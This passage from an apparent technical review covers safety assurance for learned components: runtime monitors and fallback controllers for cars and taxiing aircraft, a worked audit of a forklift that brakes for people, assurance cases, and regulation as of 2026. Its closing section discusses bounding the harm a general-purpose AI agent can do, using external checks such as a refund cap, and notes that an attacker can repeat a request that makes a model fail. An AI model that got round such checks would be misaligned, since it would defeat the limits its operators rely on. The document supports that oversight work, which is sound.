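The monitor has to switch while there is still time to recover. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can save it. If the brakes slow a car by a metres per second squared after a delay of t seconds, a car at speed v can stop within a distance d only if

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

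If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second, its highest safe speed is 64 km/h when an obstacle is 40 metres away and 43 km/h when it is 20 metres away. The monitor must start braking before the car exceeds the limit for its current distance.

The fallback must also keep the system safe from every state in which it may take over. Engineers can calculate these states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill or, for an aeroplane, a holding circle. Simulation works better for complicated vehicles, but longer manoeuvres are harder to predict accurately. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, every operating point needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, engineers must develop it or prohibit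 operation at that point.

Both conditions depend on how the vehicle responds. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change this response, so a fallback designed for the healthy system may not work. If worn brakes slow the car in the example at only half the assumed rate, it needs 71 metres to stop instead of 40.

Finally, the monitor needs an accurate estimate of the state. The formula uses the distance to the obstacle, and if that distance comes from a network that has missed the obstacle, the monitor will allow a speed that is far too high.

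### Missed errors and false alarms

Suppose a network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99 percent of them. One error per 100,000 hours then gets through. The fallback can also fail, and it gets an additional chance to do so whenever a false alarm puts it in control. If λ is the rate of dangerous errors, c the share that the monitor catches, r the rate of false alarms, and q the probability that the fallback fails after taking over, the rate of harm is

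λ · (1 − c) + (λ · c + r) · q

| Probability that the fallback fails | False alarms | Average time between harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 100,000 hours |
| 1 percent | none | 50,000 hours |
| 1 percent | one per 1,000 hours | 33,000 hours |
| 1 percent | one per 10 hours | 980 hours |

In the last row, the system is slightly more dangerous with the monitor than with the network alone. The formula probably overstates the risk from false alarms, because the fallback then takes over a vehicle that was in no danger. But a sudden stop on a motorway is also risky, and Drago and colleagues assumed that a car's stored stopping manoeuvre fails 15 percent of the time, rather than 1 percent.

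A monitor, like a redundant channel, is less effective when it shares causes of failure with the component it checks. Suppose low sun causes a tenth of the dangerous errors and also prevents the monitor from detecting them. Then 10.9 percent of all dangerous errors get through, or one per 9,200 hours. The remedy is a monitor that uses different sensors or methods from the component.

### Stopping for cars in the next lane

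An earlier design called Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, a conventional program that groups laser measurements by their geometry. Its developers showed that this detector is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. This condition gives a detection distance for each height, and therefore a maximum safe speed. If the network misses an obstacle that is dangerously close, the monitor stops the car. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it also stops for obstacles that are not in the way.

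Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reduced these needless stops by letting the monitor use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. They tested this in the CARLA simulator with a driving network called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

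| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Neither monitored car completed the route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a separate test, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to planning software that could choose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

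The reduction in needless stops is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, since ten independent runs without one only rule out collision rates above about 26 percent. The safety claim therefore depends on a proof, which assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. The proof covers cases where only obstacle detection fails, so the lane estimate has to be right.

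Lane and obstacle detection use the same network and sensor data, so glare could spoil both at once, although Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. Suppose a wrong lane estimate leads to an unsafe action 10 percent of the time by itself and misleads the monitor 50 percent of the time, and a missed obstacle always leads to an unsafe action unless the monitor intervenes. By their analysis, the probability of an unsafe action when both errors occur is then 0.10 with Perception Simplex and 0.55 with the new design. They accept this increase because neither design guarantees safety in such cases, and they argue that a car with wrong lane information would be unsafe anyway. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how often the two errors occur together, which the experiments did not measure.

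### Rules for a taxiing aircraft

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann derived a monitor's rules from simulated failures. The system does the same job as TaxiNet. Because each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, their analysis program, SYSAI, builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the most informative next test, usually near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

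In the tests, the network trained on pictures taken at 9 a.m. worked best around noon and got worse after 2 p.m. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. Dirt on the camera lens did little harm in most places but caused failures in a few. A second network was less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt.

A monitoring program called R2U2 checks rules based on such findings while the aircraft taxies. It reads the aircraft's signals once a second and can switch to the other network or to a verified fallback. The rules include the following.

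- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m.
- If the aircraft is near the right edge of the runway, it must not point further right for more than 10 seconds.
- The network's estimates must not stay frozen or jump about.
- If dirt appears in certain parts of the picture, the second network takes over.
- The system must not switch back and forth too often.

He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent violations because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms. This tolerance requires a larger safety margin, because an aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second and 10 degrees off the line moves almost 9 metres sideways in 10 seconds. The rule about the edge therefore has to apply from at least that far away, with extra room to turn back. A shorter 2023 version of the paper gives a switching rule with similar delays. The second network may take over only after 11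 a.m., if the picture has been blurred for 10 seconds and that network has not run for 20 seconds.

The time limit is easy to enforce because it needs only a clock, although it permits half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop. The rule about the edge is weaker because the position and heading it uses come from the network it is supposed to check. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centre line, the monitor won't detect a violation. He and Schumann add satellite navigation as a second source but don't treat its measurements as verified. They also give no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't calculate the monitor's benefit.

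### Unfamiliar pictures

Another kind of monitor compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It does not require the correct answer, so it can run during operation. But unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of error, because a network may process an unusual image correctly and misread an ordinary one. TaxiNet's guard instead checks for signs of error inside the network.

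The difficulty of detection also depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are. OpenOOD, a public benchmark first released in 2022, scores detectors separately on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data and on those that are very different. Detectors generally do much worse on inputs that resemble the training data. An image of a taxiway at an unusual hour is closer to this kind, because most of it looks normal.

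Even a low false-alarm rate per picture can be too high for a vehicle. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of them produces 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require ten flagged pictures in a row before the system reacts, but that takes a second, during which a car at 64 km/h travels almost 18 metres. False flags that share a cause can still come ten in a row, as with TaxiNet's guard.

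### Assurance measures during operation

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, combine a detector of this kind with other evidence. While an aircraft taxies, they calculate an "assurance measure", the probability that it is within 2 metres of the centre line, now and over the next two seconds. This measure provides a degree of confidence that a condition holds and a forecast, whereas an ordinary monitor reports only whether the condition holds.

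The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, as Scheerer did for changing light. It combines the neural network's estimates with the aircraft's probable earlier position, the detector's result and a second analysis of the picture by 280 decision trees. The aircraft can continue, slow down or stop depending on the resulting measure. Asaadi and colleagues consider the aircraft's position no longer assured when the probability of being more than 2 metres off the line reaches 30 percent. They chose this threshold with their industrial partners to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

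They compared the measure with the neural network's own estimates in simulated conditions. A violation here means the aircraft is more than 2 metres off the line. The network in the first three rows learned from afternoon pictures, and the one in the last two rows learned from pictures taken in clear weather.

| Test conditions | Violations recognised: network | Violations recognised: measure | Safe positions accepted: network | Safe positions accepted: measure |
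|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7.30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear, 10.15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7.30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12.15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear, 11.45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

At midday under cloud, a monitor that relied on the network's estimates would have missed almost every violation. The measure detected 99 percent of them but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions, so the aircraft would have kept stopping. The results are good evidence that a second reading of the same image can catch errors that the first one misses. The perfect scores call for more caution, because the paper is unclear about how much the test conditions differed from those used to build the measure. It describes the test conditions as unseen in one passage, but says in another that the data came from the environments used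 to train and test the neural network.

The threshold could also count a position as assured when there is no useful evidence of where the aircraft is. Asaadi and colleagues say that their method then spreads the probability evenly over the possible positions. It divides these into nine bands, and only the two outermost are more than 2 metres from the line. If each band gets the same probability, the aircraft has a 2/9 (22 percent) probability of being outside the limit, which is below the 30 percent threshold.

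### A table of the network's mistakes

For a few networks, engineers can list every error in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. For each system, a table gives the right advice at every point of a grid of situations. They trained networks to reproduce the tables, tested them at every grid point, and stored the right advice for each point where a network was wrong. During flight, the program checks the stored advice and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

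| System | Grid points | Network correct | Size of networks and store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbing and descending | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice at every grid point, so its certification does not depend on how good the network is; a worse network only makes the store larger. The guarantee does not apply directly between grid points, because the program rounds each situation to the nearest point. For example, the grid for turning has 41 values for the other aircraft's direction, about 9 degrees apart. Christensen and colleagues cite an earlier version of the method that used verifiers to cover whole regions instead of single points.

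They compare the sizes with the full collision-avoidance table, which takes at least 4 GiB but belongs to a larger system. Plain tables for the simplified systems, with one byte of advice per grid point, would take only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB and give the same answers. The networks therefore save no memory at this scale, though they might for the full systems. More compact storage would shrink the safety nets considerably. The method cannot be used for a camera network such as TaxiNet, because there is no complete table of correct answers for images.

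### Watching the assumptions of a proof

A proof about a vehicle holds only while its assumptions are true, and a monitor can check some of them. The stopping-distance formula assumes a maximum speed and a minimum braking rate. The monitor can read the speed from the speedometer, and measurements during ordinary braking give evidence about the braking rate. If the proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary, the monitor can compare successive laser scans to see whether anything has moved.

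Accuracy is harder to check because the monitor doesn't know the aircraft's true position. Suppose a perception contract says that the estimated position is never wrong by more than 1.5 metres. Then two successive estimates can differ by at most 3 metres more than the distance the aircraft has moved, and the monitor can check that. A larger jump proves that the network has broken the contract. The check can't detect a constant error of 5 metres, even though that also breaks the contract.

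*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating such assumptions for every learned component, including the required sensor quality, weather and response time. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on an unreliable answer. This gives the fallback controller a clear signal, provided something can detect the failure.

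### Can the network go uncertified?

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation by the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, gives the optimistic view that the network may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. ASTM likewise says that this kind of architecture lets engineers use components without the usual certification evidence and upgrade them later with few changes to the approval. This view is convincing when simple instruments measure everything the monitor needs. The cargo drone's monitor needs only the drone's position and a map to check whether it has crossed the boundary, and this check doesn't depend on the quality of the network flying the drone.

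The opposing view is that the monitor needs perception too. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise, perception errors and distribution shift carry over into the description of the world that the monitor relies on. Nagarajan and colleagues' account of F3269 supports this concern, since unverified data must be checked or conditioned before the verified parts use it. A car has no simple instrument that detects every pedestrian. Perception Simplex shows that engineers can replace part of the network's perception with a detector they can analyse, but so far its guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. For most driving, the view that the monitor needs perception is therefore closer to the truth.

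Hobbs and colleagues favour run-time assurance but say that it does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Without a proof that the monitor catches every dangerous error, the network's error rate still matters. If a network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, limiting harm to one event per 10 million hours requires a monitor that misses at most one error in 10,000, even if the fallback never fails. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence requires testing the monitor on about 30,000 dangerous errors and having it catch all of them.

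## What an audit before deployment would examine

Calculations, proofs, road tests and runtime monitors support different claims about a system, and few systems allow all four. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system should therefore first find out what kind of evidence its design permits. *Towards classes of architectural dependability assurance for machine-learning-based systems* (Scheerer, Klamroth and colleagues, 2020) proposes sorting systems into classes for this purpose, and Scheerer's dissertation develops this into a four-class scheme.

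### Four classes of assurance

The class depends on when engineers can obtain evidence that a system meets a particular requirement.

| Class | Before deployment | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysability | Engineers can predict whether the system meets the requirement | They can check it as well |
| Monitor analysability | They can predict this for some states but not for others | Monitors have to cover the other states |
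| A-posteriori analysability | They can predict nothing | They can detect violations, and learn from the logs after a failure |
| Non-analysability | They can predict nothing | They can promise nothing |

To classify a system, engineers answer five questions.

- Can they tell whether the network is working properly? The best answer is a proof, followed by a monitor that always reaches a verdict, and then by one that sometimes does. Indirect signs also count, such as whether the picture is too dark.
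- Does this check work on the network's inputs, or only on its outputs? Checking inputs is better because the system can reject a bad picture before using it.
- Can they explore all the relevant states, or at least most of them?
- Do they have adequate models of the system and its surroundings, including how both change over time?
- Is there a safe state, such as standing still, that the system can always reach?

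A system is statically analysable if engineers have good models, can explore all the relevant states, and have either a proof or a monitor that always reaches a verdict. If the monitor sometimes reaches no verdict, or the exploration misses some relevant states, the system is monitor-analysable. A system that cannot be analysed before deployment can still be a-posteriori analysable if engineers have either a proof about the network or a monitor combined with a safe state. The safe state is unnecessary if the system cannot hurt anyone.

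Scheerer applied the scheme to seven cases from the literature and from the dissertation.

| System | Requirement | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | No near-collision | Static | Proofs cover the network's advice, and the aircraft's motion is well understood |
| Robot arm that recognises objects beside a worker | Probability of success | Static | Brightness and sensor noise are measurable |
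| Perception system of a car | Probability that the planner is uncertain | Static | Scheerer assumes that the networks' uncertainty is measurable |
| Emergency brake | Probability of success | Static | Engineers can go through every combination of three measurable conditions |
| Emergency brake | Always keeps its distance | Monitor | Some states remain unexplored |
| Robot arm with a learned controller and a verified stopping planner | No collision | A-posteriori | There are too many states to explore, but the arm can always stop |
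| Steering network with 14 kinds of disturbance | Probability of success | Non-analysable | The car cannot measure some of the disturbances |

The emergency brake appears twice because the class depends on both the system and the requirement. Estimating how often the brake works is easier than showing that it always works.

A system in a better class is not necessarily safer. The arm with the learned controller makes a movement only if the planner has found a safe stop that can follow it, so the arm never causes a collision as long as the planner's assumptions hold. It still ranks below an emergency brake that might have a low probability of success.

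Engineers can also get a system into a better class by leaving conditions out of the analysis. The steering network fails the test because a car cannot measure disturbances such as a rotated or skewed image. Scheerer's reliability calculation for steering networks used only brightness and blur, so the same rules would probably class that system as statically analysable, even though the other disturbances would still occur on the road. The classes are useful for planning an audit but don't give its result, and Scheerer calls the scheme preliminary and the judgements subjective, and did not have experts in driving, robotics or aviation check them.

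### The eight steps

The following audit combines long-established steps from safety engineering with others that use methods found so far mainly in research.

| Step | Standing | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use and its limits | Established | The site, the operating instructions and the people who work there |
| 2. Trace learned outputs to the actuators | Synthesis | The architecture, the interfaces and the code around the network |
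| 3. State hazards and failure modes | Established | The hazard analysis and incident reports |
| 4. Trace each number to its data | Synthesis | Raw data, labels and a way to run the network |
| 5. Test claims of independence | Established for hardware, research for networks | The outputs of all channels on the same inputs |
| 6. Recalculate with worse values | Established | A system model that the auditor can run |
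| 7. Compare with recorded runs | Research | Complete logs and independent measurements |
| 8. Fix what triggers a new audit | Established for design changes, synthesis for the rest | Version history, supplier contracts and fault reports |

Auditors need the network's internal parameters only if a claim depends on a proof about the network or on a monitor that reads its neurons. If a supplier won't provide the data behind a number, auditors can treat the number as an assumption and use a more pessimistic value instead.

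### A forklift that should brake for people

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift with an AI system that is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. In the paper's invented scenario, the system doesn't recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The example below applies the eight steps to such a forklift, and all the numbers in it are assumptions.

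The forklift works indoors on a dry, level floor at up to 3 metres per second. A camera with a neural network looks for people, a laser scanner looks for obstacles, and the forklift brakes if either detects something. The buyer accepts at most one failure to brake per 10,000 times a person gets in its way. The limits exclude use outdoors, on ramps or in a cold store where the lens could fog up.

When tracing the network's output to the brake, the auditor also needs to know in which situations the output matters. Scheerer describes how Dreossi and colleagues find these situations. They analyse the system once with a perfect network and once with one that is always wrong. Where the outcome is the same both times, the network makes no difference, so they search for its errors only in the remaining situations.

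Suppose the forklift's brake responds after 0.3 seconds and then slows it by 3 metres per second squared. From its full speed of 3 metres per second, the forklift travels 0.9 metres before the brake responds and another 1.5 metres while braking, for a total of 2.4 metres. If people can step out 2 metres ahead, even a perfect network can't prevent a collision. Lowering the speed limit to 2.6 metres per second reduces the stopping distance to 1.9 metres, so the network's accuracy can then affect whether the forklift hits someone.

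The main hazard is hitting a person, and sudden braking could also throw the load off the forks. The auditor links each hazard to specific errors, such as missing a person, detecting one too late or reporting one who isn't there. Fault trees and failure mode analysis are the standard tools for this.

The manufacturer says that the camera's network misses 1 percent of people in the forklift's way and the scanner misses 0.1 percent. The auditor finds that the network's figure comes from 20 misses in 2,000 staged approaches, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. But every approach involved an upright employee in a reflective vest, so the tests give little evidence of how often the network would miss someone crouching beside a pallet. The auditor should also check who labelled the pictures, whether any of them came from the training data, and whether the tests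 used the same chip as the forklift.

Multiplying the two miss rates gives one failure in 100,000, which is correct only if the misses are independent. The auditor can test this by running both sensors on the same 2,000 approaches. If the misses are independent, the scanner should miss an average of 0.02 of the 20 approaches that the camera missed, so even one joint miss would be strong evidence of a common cause. In this example, the auditor finds that a raised load blocks the view of both sensors on about one occasion in 1,000.

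The auditor then repeats the calculation with worse values. If the camera misses 3 percent, the scanner misses 0.3 percent, and a load blocks both on one occasion in 500, the brake fails about once in 480. Retraining the camera's network would barely help, because even with a perfect network the brake would still fail once in 500. Moving one sensor where the load can't block it reduces the rate to about one in 11,000, which just meets the requirement.

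Confirming that result directly would take 30,000 staged approaches without a failure. The auditor can learn more from events that happen often. Suppose the system model says that the network misses a person in 5 percent of pictures, independently each time. An hour of recordings with a person in view, at ten pictures a second, should then contain three misses in a row only four or five times. If there are 200 such runs, the model is wrong, and the auditor has learned this without an accident. This check requires good logs. In Ståhl and Romani's scenario, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

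Finally, the manufacturer and the buyer agree in advance on what will trigger a new audit. For the forklift, the list could include a new version of the network, a moved sensor, a different warehouse, new work clothes and any joint miss. Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adds another trigger, evidence that contradicts an earlier assumption. Operators may then have to restrict the system or take it out of service until engineers have a new argument for its safety. Good operating experience can justify looser limits, but only after engineers recheck the argument.

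### Assurance cases and AMLAS

An assurance case organises the audit's calculations, test results and judgements into an argument for a main claim, such as "the forklift is acceptably safe in this warehouse". Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the argument as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions.

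Burton and Herd support the top claim about a learned component with five others:

- The safety requirements for the network are complete.
- The training and test data are good enough.
- The design can meet the requirements, with safeguards for the remaining errors.
- Tests and proofs show that the trained network meets them.
- The operators can detect and correct problems that appear in use.

Richard Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS (Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 as a method for building such a case while developing the network. Its six stages cover the scope, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and the part of the argument that uses it. If one requirement is that the forklift detects crouching people, for example, the developers have to show at the data stage that they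 collected enough pictures of them. When the evidence at one stage is too weak, they return to an earlier one.

AMLAS gives developers a sequence of steps and a pattern for the safety argument, but they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They can set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, or reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. A good safety case does both, because a network that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build and still be too dangerous to drive a car.

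### How much confidence an argument deserves

Suppose the forklift's assurance case concludes that the brake fails once in 10,000 occasions, and there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong. If the true rate would then be one in 100, the overall probability of failure is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

This is six times the permitted limit, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An auditor therefore has to assess the argument as well as its conclusion.

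Burton and Herd use an earlier proposal by Hawkins and colleagues to separate the safety argument from an argument about how far to trust it. The second argument covers whether the stated context is right, whether the evidence is sound, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Burton and Herd then sort the remaining doubts into four levels, which the forklift can illustrate.

| Level | Kind of doubt | Forklift |
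|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether a worker steps out today |
| 2 | Limited precision of the measurement | 20 misses in 2,000 approaches |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Everyone wore a reflective vest |
| 4 | Missing knowledge of how the system works | Nobody thought of the raised load |

Statistics can't reduce doubts at the fourth level, and the best remedy for them is sometimes a simpler requirement. In one of Burton and Herd's examples, engineers can't completely define what a pedestrian looks like. They could instead require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that they no longer need the definition.

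Other researchers try to express confidence as a number. Bayesian methods assign each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. Dempster-Shafer methods also let assessors leave some belief uncommitted, for example by assigning 0.7 to a claim being true, 0.1 to its being false, and 0.2 to neither. Baconian methods count how many of the identified reasons for doubt the engineers have eliminated.

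Confidence in an argument depends heavily on how assessors combine their judgements of its claims. If an argument needs ten claims and assessors have 95 percent confidence in each, their confidence that all ten are true is about 60 percent when errors in the claims are independent. It falls to 50 percent if at most one claim can be wrong, and rises to 95 percent if the claims are always wrong together.

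A more serious objection is that nobody has calibrated the scores. Assessors are well calibrated if about 95 percent of the claims they assign 95 percent confidence are true. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but a claim that a brake fails less than once in 10,000 occasions may go untested for years. Burton and Herd note that the scores rest on subjective judgements. In a 2017 review of proposed methods, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results, and showed that they could produce implausible ones.

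Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, relies less on a single score. Its users look for specific reasons why each claim could be false, called defeaters, and record how they resolved each one or why the remaining risk is acceptable. They can also use probabilities as one part of the assessment. This suits learned components better, because engineers can learn what to fix from a defeater such as "both sensors are behind the load", but not from a confidence score of 0.87. The method still depends on somebody thinking of each defeater.

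### What authorities accept in December 2026

Authorities have published much guidance on learned components but few binding rules.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | AI in aviation | Guidance, latest version from June 2026 |
| EASA proposal 2025-07 | General requirements for AI in aviation | Proposed rules, not yet adopted in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aircraft systems with machine learning | Draft, target date 31 December 2026 |
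| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles without a fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Published, first edition 2020 |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into those that assist people (Level 1), those that team up with people (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). For learned components, EASA expects a W-shaped development process. The traditional V-shaped process goes from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W adds stages for preparing data, training the network and verifying the result. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers must also show that the network behaves stably throughout its operational design domain and quantify how well it generalises to new inputs.

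EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and describes them as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so they probably would not cover a system that taxis an aircraft with no pilot watching. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to public comments. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA had not published that proposal as of September 2026.

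The industry's own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, still called it a draft in October, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG 114*, gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

Aviation also grades systems by development assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues cite research showing that some learned components, including one that recognises runway signs, can fit existing processes up to level C, which corresponds to major failures. This does not mean the components have been approved. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes an EASA manager as saying that early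 in 2026 the agency might certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft. It is unclear whether this happened or at what level.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of ISO 21448 to AI, and UL 4600 lists what a safety case must cover without setting a maximum failure rate. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal law does not require them to follow any of these standards. Waymo's system, which carries passengers without a driver under state permits in California, is the clearest example of authorities allowing a system with learned components into service. The permits do not assign the system a criticality level like those in aviation or ISO 26262.

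The EU's AI Act affects aircraft and cars only indirectly, because its requirements for high-risk systems reach them through each industry's own laws. Under the original timetable, those requirements would have applied to other high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

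The package also affects the forklift because, according to the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani, it exempted machinery from direct application of the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission now has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate law on machinery. Until then, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. For the next year and a half, a buyer who wants an audit like the one above may have to require it in the contract.

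### General-purpose models and agents

Developers of general-purpose AI have begun to adopt assurance cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates that keep the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The templates add types of claim that engineers rarely needed for components such as brakes. For example, developers may claim that a language model is unable to help with a serious cyberattack. If the claim is true, they don't need to estimate how often the model would help.

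Developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and a new way of prompting it may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against. Lee and colleagues therefore include a template for arguing that a system is no worse than the process it replaces. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the earlier process may never have passed a safety assessment.

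The templates organise the evidence, but a failure probability like the forklift's needs three things that a general-purpose model usually lacks.

A system model needs a limited number of states, and 15 were enough for TaxiNet. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ paths, and real agents can also write any text or program.

The calculation also needs an operational profile. People use a chatbot for new purposes every month, and some of them try to make it fail. If one request in a million makes a model do something dangerous, randomly chosen requests will rarely cause the failure, but an attacker who has found such a request can repeat it, and the model may then fail every time.

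Finally, the deployed component has to stay the same as the one tested. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model from another company, which may update it without notice. By the zero-failure rule, a target of one failure in 100,000 tasks requires 300,000 tasks without a failure, and an update can make that record out of date. Lee and colleagues propose updating the safety case automatically as new test results arrive, which would quickly show when evidence is missing but wouldn't supply it.

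Engineers can avoid part of the problem by checking what a model produces instead of assuring the model itself. Tan did this with an AI-written program that describes the shape of part of an aircraft wing. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before anyone used it, and it passed them all. A later stress calculation gave favourable values, but there was not enough evidence that they would stay the same on a finer grid, so Tan referred the decision to an engineer. The checks cover only requirements that someone has stated precisely.

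Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar approach for vehicles and robots. A general-purpose model may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but it does not control the machine directly, and a verified controller can take over.

The same approach can limit what an office agent does. Suppose an agent handles refunds, and a separate program allows at most 100 refunds a day of up to 50 dollars each. The company can then lose at most 5,000 dollars a day through refunds, whatever the model does and however often its supplier updates it. But the program does not limit harm from what the agent writes to customers. If the agent gives someone dangerous advice about a faulty heater, no simple check is likely to catch it.
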